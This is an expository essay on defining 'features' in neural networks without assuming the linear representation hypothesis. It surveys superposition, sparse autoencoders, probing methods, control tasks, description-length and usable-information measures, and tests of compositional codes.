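# Defining a "feature" in neural networks without assuming linear representation

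## Activations, features and the linear representation hypothesis

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it, usually in terms of *features*. Researchers report, for instance, that a language model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, or one for security vulnerabilities in code. They usually define a feature as a direction in activation space, the space of the network's internal states. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, uses this definition.

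That definition assumes the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), the empirical claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space and combine them by addition. If a network stored something in another format, it would not qualify as a feature under this definition, so no feature could count against the hypothesis. Several groups of researchers have proposed definitions that assume less. To compare them, we need to know what the LRH claims and which of those claims a definition can drop while keeping the rest.

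### Two features in a plane

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers called an activation vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. Language models have thousands of axes, but two are enough for an illustration. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a network encodes "dogs" as [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" as [0.6, 1.8], and it encodes the sentence "dogs jump" as their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. If features can also vary in degree, a text with twice as much "dogs" would contribute [4.0, −0.6], and the total with "jump" would be [4.6, 1.2].

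The standard tool for recovering features from the total alone is a probe, a function trained to predict some property of the input from the activation vector. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results (some also add a constant). The obvious weights for "dogs" come from its own vector, but measuring [2.6, 1.5] along that direction gives 1.16 instead of the correct 1, because the "jump" vector points slightly in the same direction. The weights (0.476, −0.159) avoid this error because they are at right angles to "jump". Up to rounding, they give 1 for "dogs jump", 0 for "jump" alone and 2 for the text in which the "dogs" feature is doubled.

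A linearly represented feature has two vectors, one that the network adds to the activations and one that recovers the feature's value from them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call these the representation vector and the probe vector. They prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the two can be almost perpendicular, so the phrase "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous.

A probe shows that information is present in the activation vector, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. To test that, researchers use interventions, in which they change the activation vector partway through the computation, run the remaining layers, and look at the output. If later layers use the direction [2.0, −0.3], adding it to the vector for "jump" should make the network continue as if the text had mentioned dogs. The best-known real case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's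 Claude 3 Sonnet, which steered the model's output toward the bridge when it was turned up.

### More features than dimensions

The axes of activation space often correspond to individual neurons, and early interpretability researchers looked for one feature per neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image, but many are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that is strongly active for two distinct concepts, where interventions on the neuron affect the model's behaviour for both.

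*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost orthogonal directions and using few at a time. Suppose we add a third feature to the plane, "sleep", with the vector [−1.5, −1.0]. No nonzero pair of weights is at right angles to both "jump" and "sleep", so the "dogs" probe now returns −0.56 for a text about sleep alone. A network can remove that error with a non-linear step that sets negative numbers to zero. But when dogs and sleep occur together, the probe returns 0.44, and no equally simple step corrects it. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, that is, rarely active at the same time.

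Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn this arrangement. They trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

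If real networks do the same, their neurons are the wrong place to look for features, and researchers need a method for finding the directions. The most common method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then multiplies each number by a learned vector and adds the results. Training brings the sum close to the original vector. The learned vectors form a dictionary, and each entry is a candidate feature.

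An SAE can output only sums of scaled, fixed vectors, so it will describe any activations in that form, even ones that the network did not build that way. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for the LRH. It would be better evidence if different SAEs found the same features, but the findings on this conflict. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes SAE features as underdetermined because they do not form a unique decomposition of a model's activity, and earlier experiments had found that SAEs differing only in their random seed learn different features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models (networks that turn a text into a single vector). About 70% of the features found by SAEs with some 4,000 dictionary entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072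 entries. This is roughly what we would expect if the activations were sums of directions from a fixed set. But the test compares SAEs only with each other, so it would miss any structure that no SAE can express.

### What the word refers to

"Feature" is hard to define partly because researchers use the word for different kinds of thing. The "dogs" feature may be a property of the input, namely that the text mentions dogs. It may be a function that assigns each text a number for how much it concerns dogs. Garg and colleagues define features this way, and they point out that such functions exist whether or not any language model does. The feature may also be the vector [2.0, −0.3] in one layer of one network. Or it may be a variable in the network's computation, an intermediate result that later layers take as input.

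*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses separate terms for three things: the feature is a pattern in the input, the feature vector encodes that pattern, and the feature activation is a number measuring how strongly the pattern is present. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions and circuit components, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

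In practice, the meanings also apply to different things. Most functions of the input leave no usable trace in a given network, and a network may use variables that are not properties of the input. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a counter in a program's loop. A network might well keep such a counter and rely on it, even though it corresponds to nothing in the text. A researcher who inspects only the texts on which the counter is active would struggle to recognise it.

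### The definitions of 2022

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions in their 2022 paper and raised objections to each of them.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes far too much. "Cat", "car", "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" all qualify, although only the first two seem to be features and the others seem to be mixtures of them. The definition also doesn't explain why the same few functions keep appearing in different networks.

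Another definition restricts features to properties that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues object that this leaves out too much, because AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. The definition is also too broad, because it depends on what people understand and so includes many properties that a given network ignores.

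Elhage and colleagues wrote "Toy Models of Superposition" with a particular definition in mind, that a feature is any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. More exactly, something is a feature if there is some model size at which it gets its own neuron. A property that a small network holds in superposition still counts as a feature if a larger network would give it a neuron. This definition works for curve detectors, which appear in many kinds of vision models above a certain size. It helps little with features that researchers only suspect or have only seen in superposition, as Elhage and colleagues admit in a footnote, though a definition would be most useful for those features.

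Elhage and colleagues also call the definition slightly circular. Suppose the larger network has a neuron that responds to cats and to cars. Either "cat or car" is a feature with its own neuron, or the neuron is polysemantic and the network is still too small. Deciding between these requires already knowing which properties are single features, which the definition was meant to settle. The definition is also hard to use for testing the LRH, because a neuron is one axis, so a property that needs two coordinates could never have its own neuron or count as a feature. Smith similarly argues that the definition presupposes that the properties exist and that a large enough network would represent each of them by a single direction. Elhage and colleagues were not much attached to the definition and thought it important not to settle on one too early.

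### Four assumptions in one hypothesis

In symbols, the linear picture says that the activation vector for an input $x$ is

$$a(x) = z_1(x)\,w_1 + z_2(x)\,w_2 + \dots + z_m(x)\,w_m ,$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its vector. Only the step from features to activations is linear. The features themselves are almost certainly complicated, non-linear functions of the input. Four assumptions usually travel together under the name of linearity:

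- One-dimensionality: each feature occupies a single direction $w_i$. A feature whose values lay on a circle would need a plane.
- Additivity: the activation vector is the sum of the contributions of the features present. What "dogs" contributes does not depend on whether "jump" is there too.
- Intensity scaling: a feature's strength is the length of its contribution, and its meaning is the direction. Doubling a contribution gives more of the same feature and never a different one.
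- Linear readout: a linear function of the activation vector recovers the feature's value.

The formula expresses the first three but not linear readout. Elhage and colleagues treated linear readout as a consequence of the formula, as did many later papers. Garg and colleagues show that it is a stronger requirement. Suppose at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ neurons are enough to store and recover all the features. If the decoder has to be linear, the network needs at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ neurons, and about $k^2\log m$ is enough. Ignoring logarithms, ten times as many simultaneously active features require ten times as many neurons with unrestricted decoding and a hundred times as many with linear decoding. A network could therefore satisfy the formula even if no linear probe can recover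 its features.

Conversely, linear readout can hold when one-dimensionality and intensity scaling fail. For example, a network could store a temperature $z$ as the point $(z, z^2)$. A linear probe that takes the first coordinate recovers the temperature perfectly, but the points lie along a parabola, and doubling the temperature does not double the vector. A successful linear probe is therefore evidence for linear readout but not for the other properties on the list.

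Elhage and colleagues' reasons for expecting linearity divide along the same lines. A neuron that matches its input against a template fires more as the match improves, which favours intensity scaling. The next layer begins with a linear function, so it can pick out a linearly readable feature in one step, which supports linear readout. They add that separate directions may let a network generalise to inputs unlike those it has seen, which seems to bear mostly on additivity. They allow that a network with several layers could build a non-linear representation and retrieve information from it, but their intuition is that this would generally be inefficient.

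The four assumptions can fail separately, so calling a rival definition "non-linear" is uninformative without specifying which of them it drops. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, later restated linearity as additivity and intensity scaling, which allows features to have more than one dimension.

### How much the hypothesis claims

The LRH is also vague about how many features it covers. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak LRH, that some or many of the features networks use are directions in activation space, from a strong LRH, that all or the vast majority are. He thought the weak version was well supported and the strong one speculative, and he warned that even many examples of linear features are little evidence for the strong version. He also identified a separate assumption, monosemanticity, which holds that each direction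 has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. The strong LRH could be true of a network whose directions were mostly unintelligible. A long enough list of features would completely describe the network only if both assumptions held, and Smith doubted that such a list exists.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are represented linearly, can't be falsified, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. The strong version is falsifiable, and they list published counterexamples to it. This matters because many papers rely on the hypothesis. They counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial fraction of the literature they review invokes it mainly to justify linear tools such as probes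 and SAEs.

They propose replacing the general question with claims about linear representation that specify a model, a location in it, a feature and a distribution of data, since the answer can change with any of these. Their clearest example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. When researchers probed the same network for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Results can also depend on the data. A set of word vectors called GloVe reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test ("*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?") and fewer than 30% in a larger one. As for location, the mathematical arguments for linearity mostly concern a network's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle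 layers.

A claim should also specify, according to Lee and colleagues, whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use. Formation is a matter of what the network has put into the activation vector. Let $y(x)$ be the feature's true value and $\ell$ a measure of error. The feature is linearly represented if there are weights $W$ and a constant $b$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell\big(W a(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon ,$$

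meaning that on data from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ a linear probe's average error stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ fixed in advance. Use concerns what happens afterwards. The network uses the representation if a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in the output. Probes bear on formation and interventions on use, and a good result on one does not establish the other. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a definition by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben with the same two parts: a component represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction.

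This is more precise, but the formation condition requires only linear readout. The temperature on its parabola meets this condition. So does a circle of seven evenly spaced points for the days of the week, since a linear probe can compute one score per day and choose the highest, even though Lee and colleagues list circular weekdays among the counterexamples to the strong LRH. Peng and colleagues, writing a month later, also state the LRH formally, but their version is nearly the opposite. They postulate the sum above, with few features active at a time and the directions far enough apart for some decoder, not necessarily linear, to recover the features. This requires everything on the list except linear readout, which is all the formation condition requires, so a network could satisfy either statement of the LRH and violate the other.

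## Why "any decodable property" is too weak a definition

The formation condition assumes linearity only in its choice of probe, so an obvious way to drop the assumption is to allow any probe. A feature of a layer would then be any property of the input that some probe can recover from the activation vector. This definition places no restriction on format, so it would include properties stored on circles, on parabolas or in scrambled codes. However, it is too weak because it would also include every other property.

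### Every function of the input qualifies

The argument's two premises are that different inputs produce different activation vectors and that a decoder may be any function, however complicated. The second premise is part of the definition itself.

Now take any function $f$ of the input, for example whether a text has a prime number of letters. Since no two inputs share an activation vector, a decoder $g$ can look up which input produced a given vector and apply $f$ to that input. Then $g(a(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$, so $f$ is decodable and counts as a feature. The same argument works for every $f$, even one that assigns 0 or 1 to each text by a coin toss.

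Only the premise that different texts get distinct vectors can be doubted on empirical grounds. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) defend it for BERT, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector depending on the rest of the sentence. They argue that two sentences would almost never share a vector, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. The premise can fail, since computers store numbers with limited precision and some networks merge inputs, but this changes little. If a network gives two texts the same vector, the only functions that can no longer be decoded are those that distinguish the two texts. An experiment also uses a finite sample of texts, and the argument holds as long as the vectors in that sample differ.

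Pimentel and colleagues state the conclusion in terms of mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ its sequence of BERT vectors, and $T$ some grammatical property. Then

$$I(T;R)=I(T;S).$$

The vectors can be computed from the sentence, and the sentence can be computed back from the vectors. Neither computation can add information about $T$, so the vectors and the sentence must contain the same amount of it. The same proof applies to a network with random weights, or to a compressed file containing the sentence. Decoding $T$ with an unrestricted decoder therefore shows only that the text contains information about $T$, not that the network has learned anything about it.

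### Four points on a square

A linear decoder excludes some properties. For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is +1 if the text mentions dogs and −1 if it doesn't, and the second does the same for jumping. The four possible activation vectors are the corners of a square. There are 16 ways to label the corners yes or no, and each labeling is a property of the text, such as "mentions dogs" or "mentions dogs but not jumping".

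A straight line can separate the yes corners from the no corners in 14 of the 16 cases. The exceptions are "mentions exactly one of the two" and its opposite, "mentions both or neither", where diagonally opposite corners share a label. A linear function's value at the centre of the square is the average of its values at the two ends of either diagonal. If it were positive at both ends of one diagonal and negative at both ends of the other, its value at the centre would be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

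Adding the product of the two coordinates as a third axis moves the corners to (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), which form a tetrahedron. A plane can separate any one corner or any pair of corners from the rest, so all 16 labelings are now separable. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) describes the general construction. Adding products of coordinates as new axes turns curved boundaries in the old space into flat ones in the new space.

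The third coordinate adds no information, since it is the product of the first two, but it changes what a linear decoder can recover. Linear decodability therefore depends on how the network arranges its information, and a definition of a feature should depend on this too.

Lee and colleagues' Othello-playing network looks like a real instance of the square. A stone is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is about to move, or if neither is true. If the network stores ownership and whose turn it is along separate directions, a line can't separate black stones from white ones. Linear probes did much worse on colour than on ownership, as this would predict. An unrestricted probe would have decoded both, so its results would not have indicated that the network tracks ownership.

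### When a linear decoder excludes nothing

Cover's counting theorem gives the number of separable labelings in general. For $p$ points in $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate

$$C(p,d)=2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

of the $2^p$ labelings, provided that the points are in general position (in the plane, no three on a line). For the square, $C(4,2)=2(1+3+3)=14$, and with the extra axis $C(4,3)=2(1+3+3+1)=16$. Orhan (2014) sets out a proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, for boundaries through the origin; letting the boundary lie anywhere is equivalent to adding one dimension. The proof adds one point at a time. Each separable labeling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. A boundary that has to pass through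 a given point has one degree of freedom fewer, so $C(p+1,d)=C(p,d)+C(p,d-1)$, and the formula follows.

If there are at most $d+1$ points, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and the total is $2^p$, so every labeling is separable. With $2(d+1)$ points, exactly half of the labelings are separable. Cover describes this as a capacity of two patterns per adjustable weight. In an activation space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labeling of 4,097 texts and has an even chance of fitting a random labeling of 8,194. For 9,000 texts, the chance is below one in a quadrillion. The number of points per dimension therefore determines whether linear readout is a demanding condition or an empty one.

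Features with few values are a particular problem. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, a line can separate 44 of the 128 possible sets of days from the remaining days. These are the sets that form an unbroken run, such as the weekend, or contain all or none of the days. But activation space has thousands of dimensions, and if the seven points depart even slightly from the plane in independent directions, all 128 sets become linearly separable. An arbitrary set such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday then meets the condition just as the weekend does.

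Testing the probe on new texts solves part of the problem, because no probe can predict coin tosses that it hasn't seen. Cover warns that a linear device needs many training patterns before it is likely to classify a new one unambiguously. But new texts don't help when the same items appear in both the training and test texts, as all seven days of the week and most words will.

### Restricting the decoder

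The usual repair is to limit which decoders count. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give this idea a general form in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of predictors. Each takes an activation vector $a$, or nothing, and returns a probability for every possible value $y$ of the property. The usable information that the activations $A$ provide about the property $Y$ is

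$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[a](y)\big].$$

The first term is the smallest average error that a predictor from the family can achieve without seeing the vector, and the second is the smallest it can achieve with the vector. Xu and colleagues require that a predictor always be able to ignore the vector, so the difference is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

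When the four corners of the square are equally likely, a linear classifier has zero bits of usable information about "exactly one of the two". Adding the product of the two coordinates as a third raises this to one bit, while the mutual information is one bit in both cases. Computation can therefore create usable information, but it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. If the key is public, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, but a reader with limited computing power can predict the label only from the plain text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same framework to distinguish the information a representation contains from the information a downstream model can use.

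This blocks the triviality argument, because a later layer can now have more information about a property than the input does. It doesn't solve the weekday problem, because if the seven points are in general position, a linear family still has full usable information about all 128 sets of days.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn the control task only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

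| Activations | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

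The large non-linear probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on memorisation, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Accuracy also differs little between ELMo's second layer and an untrained network, while selectivity differs by almost 11 points. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, non-linear probes were more accurate even after tuning for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang infer that the simpler probes can't extract some syntactic information, and they don't conclude that probes should always be linear.

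Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as the standard check on probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes on internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning. These probes predict whether transplanting a state will lead to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

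However, selectivity assumes that success on the random task reflects the probe and not the representation. This assumption is weak because the activations contain the identity of each word, so a probe can recover random tags that depend only on the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompting-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although another comparison in the same paper suggested otherwise.

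### Charging for the decoder

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose also counting the information needed to specify the decoder. In their setup, a sender has the activation vectors and the labels, while a receiver has only the vectors. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because the sender only has to correct the probe's mistakes, but the receiver needs the probe too, so the message must also encode it.

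In one version the sender transmits the probe's weights, and weights that need less precision cost less. In the other, called online coding, the sender transmits the first block of labels with no model. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. If there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks end at $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$, the total length is

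$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid a_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A regularity that a probe can learn from few examples makes the message short.

Voita and Titov applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, a standard probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But when the sender transmitted the weights, the random tags took 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. On the next layer, they took 470 and 85. Across ten probe designs on the lowest layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight and description length in none. Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones better than accuracy does. In one comparison, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained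 one, while the online codes took 192 and 294 kilobits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses probes of this kind.

This method is useful for a definition because arbitrary properties take more bits to describe, so the definition doesn't have to forbid any type of decoder. On average, no probe can encode coin-toss labels in fewer bits than a plain list. But the method has no cut-off, and it isn't obvious how much compression should make a property a feature. On the layer just mentioned, the real tags compressed about 60-fold relative to a list, but the random tags still compressed about 11-fold, because words recur. The method also measures only one property at a time. Proposals that measure the description length of a whole code address a different question and are covered in the next section.

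### Can the next layer use it?

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, restrict the decoder with the network's next step in mind. They distinguish two definitions for a yes/no feature $f$. It has a weak linear representation if there is a vector $r$ such that $r\cdot a(x)$ is always lower when $f(x)=0$ than when $f(x)=1$. This is linear separability, the condition that Cover's theorem counts. It has an ε-linear representation if

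$$|r\cdot a(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every input }x,$$

where $r$ may include a constant.

The argument for the stricter version is that networks combine features. Two properties can each be linearly separable with such a small gap between yes and no that no next layer can make "both are true" separable. If both instead have ε-linear representations, one neuron can compute "both are true" with error below $2\varepsilon$ by adding the two read-off values, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero.

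This definition handles arbitrary sets of weekdays better. A read-off vector for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" would have to magnify the points' slight departures from the plane, along with anything else that varies in those directions from one text to another, so its error would usually exceed ε. But the definition also rejects the individual days. On an exact circle, one line can separate Monday from the other six days, but every linear read-off for Monday is wrong by at least 0.40 on some day, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0.5. Hänni and colleagues also describe a version that sets negative read-off values to zero and averages the error over inputs. Under that version, all seven days can be read off perfectly if the read-off can include a constant. Whether "Monday" counts as a feature therefore depends on whether the definition allows a single non-linear step of a kind that the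 network itself performs.

The ε-linear definition is too permissive in another way, because even accurate linear readout can hold for vast numbers of properties that training did not put in the network. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights will almost certainly give an ε-linear representation of "both are true" for every pair of its input features, if few features are active at once. With 1,000 input features, there are 499,500 such pairs. For a fixed ε, the number of neurons required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't give the width a particular network would need. Hänni and colleagues see the result as a reason to think that real networks could easily learn to compute in superposition, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to define a feature.

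### The objection that the restriction is arbitrary

Pimentel and colleagues reject restricted probes altogether. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain about a property, every probe gives a lower bound, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task. They also question penalising probes for memorisation, as selectivity does, since memorisation is part of knowing a language. Limiting a probe to one hidden layer also seems a poor way to keep it simple, since such a network can approximate practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

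Their experiments suggest that an unrestricted decoder isn't available in practice. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, using the best probes they could train in eleven languages. In theory, BERT can't contain less information about parts of speech than fastText, because its vectors determine which word they came from. But in their estimates, BERT came out ahead in only five languages and was 4.2% behind in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the impossible results to limited training data. They conclude that researchers should stop asking how much information is present and develop a rigorous measure of how easily it can be extracted.

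Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) answer part of the objection in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* by showing that the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task also holds in information-theoretic terms. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a baseline that removes the context from a word's vector. According to Zhu and Rudzicz, this baseline and Hewitt and Liang's random tags have the same error apart from irrelevant terms, and in experiments both lead to much the same choice of probes.

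The better reason to restrict the decoder is that the rest of the network is restricted too. A later layer can't look up which sentence produced a vector. It applies a linear function and then a fixed non-linear step, with a limited number of neurons. Pimentel and colleagues grant that simple probes may reveal whether information is easy to use downstream. The network can't use a property that only an enormous decoder can recover, which is a principled reason to exclude it from the definition.

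Limiting decoders to what later layers can compute is less arbitrary, but it still leaves a choice between what the next layer can compute and what all the remaining layers can compute together. The property "exactly one of dogs and jumping" doesn't count as a feature if decoders must be linear, but it does if they can use one more layer. There may be only a linear step left just before the output, so the same arrangement of points could count as a feature early in the network but not at the end. Both options also include properties that a network of the same shape could use with suitable weights, even if this network doesn't use them.

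### What a definition has to do

These attempts suggest four requirements for a definition of a feature.

- It must exclude something. Unrestricted decoding excludes nothing, and linear readout excludes nothing when there are few points for each dimension. In particular, a good definition should tell "weekend" from an arbitrary set of days even when a linear probe can recover both.
- It must be stable across equivalent descriptions. If we stretch or rotate the axes of a layer and undo the change in the weights that read from it, the network computes the same outputs, so its features shouldn't change. Linear readout passes this test. Description length may not, since the cost of a probe's weights can depend on the axes. Unrestricted decoding is stable under every one-to-one change of coordinates, even one that scrambles the points, which is why it can't exclude anything. A definition therefore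 has to specify which changes leave the features alone, and the natural limit is what the later layers can undo.
- It must concern the network and not only the data. An untrained network scores almost as well as ELMo on parts of speech, and a random layer represents every pairwise combination of its inputs. Comparing against such baselines helps, but a probe of any kind still shows only that the information is available. Definitions based on what later layers do with it try to close this gap, though they face a parallel triviality problem if the match between network and explanation is unrestricted.
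- It must be testable. Someone who applies the definition to a given layer should be able to get the answer no. With a probe, this means choosing the family of decoders, the tolerance and the data before seeing the results, because almost any property will pass for some choice of the three.

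## What separates composed features from arbitrary points

A probe tests one property at a time, but determining whether a network builds its representations from parts requires considering all of its activation vectors together. Here, a representation is composed if the vector for each input is a simple function of a few reusable parts, and arbitrary if it amounts to a lookup table that lists an unrelated vector for every input. This distinction doesn't assume that the parts are directions or that they are summed, so it suggests defining features as the reusable parts, without relying on the LRH.

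An additive code can be much smaller than a lookup table. An input with ten two-valued features can be in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states. A lookup table needs 1,024 vectors, one for each state. An additive code needs at most 20, one for each value of each feature. Eleven are enough if one represents a starting state and each of the others represents the change that one feature makes. With twenty features, the additive code needs at most 40 vectors, while the lookup table needs more than a million.

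Linear probes can fail to distinguish the additive code from the lookup table. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, they could almost always recover all ten features from both the additive code and the lookup table's 1,024 unrelated vectors.

### The parallelogram test

Suppose a network sees cubes and eggs that are either blue or red. If its code is additive, changing red to blue changes the activation vector by the same amount whatever the shape:

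$$a(\text{blue cube})-a(\text{red cube})=a(\text{blue egg})-a(\text{red egg}).$$

The four vectors are then the corners of a parallelogram. The table below applies this test to three codes. All three start from the vectors (3, 1) for blue and (1, 1) for red. The additive code adds (0, 1) for a cube and (2, 3) for an egg. The other two leave the colour vector unchanged for a cube and rotate it for an egg, one by 90° and the other by 180°.

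| Code | Blue cube | Red cube | Blue egg | Red egg | Blue − red, cubes | Blue − red, eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (5, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Quarter turn | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Half turn | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

Both rotation codes fail the test, but each needs only five numbers, for two colour vectors and an angle. The additive code needs six, for three vectors, and a lookup table needs eight. A general rotation in 100 dimensions takes 4,950 numbers, so a rotation code uses fewer numbers than a lookup table only when many colours share the rotation. With 100 colours and two shapes, the additive code would take 10,100 numbers, the rotation code 14,950 and the lookup table 20,000. Failing the parallelogram test therefore rules out additivity but not composition, which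 matters because some of the binding schemes discussed in a later section also transform vectors instead of adding them.

A linear probe can still separate the colours in the quarter-turn code. The weights (1, 2) give 5 for both blue objects and 3 and 1 for the red ones. No linear probe can separate the colours in the half-turn code, because the line between the two blue objects crosses the line between the two red ones. However, its four points do form a parallelogram if we replace colour with the property "blue cube or red egg". Having that property adds (2, 0) for both shapes. So a code can also fail the test because the researcher chose the wrong features, as happened with stone colour in the Othello network.

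Two colours are too few to show that a code is composed by something like rotation. Rotating, stretching and shifting can move any two points in a plane onto any other two, so even a lookup table would pass the test. With three or more colours, the same transformation has to reproduce the relative distances between them all, which is almost never possible if the vectors are unrelated.

### Tree reconstruction error

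Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turns this kind of test into a measure that works for any way of combining parts, provided that the researcher specifies it. The procedure also requires a known analysis of each input, called a derivation, such as ⟨blue, cube⟩ or a sentence's syntax tree. It has four steps:

1. Choose a distance $\delta$ between vectors and a composition function that combines two vectors into one.
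2. Give every primitive part, such as "blue", a vector $\eta$ that is free to vary.
3. For each input $x_i$, combine the vectors of its parts in the order given by its derivation $d_i$. This produces a prediction $\hat a_\eta(d_i)$.
4. Adjust the part vectors until the predictions are as close as possible to the network's actual vectors.

The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error:

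$$\mathrm{TRE}=\min_{\eta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta\big(a(x_i),\,\hat a_\eta(d_i)\big).$$

The three codes in the table have errors of 0, 0.71 and 1 when the composition function is addition and the distance is ordinary distance. If the composition function instead rotates the colour vector by an angle that depends on the shape, both rotation codes have an error of 0.

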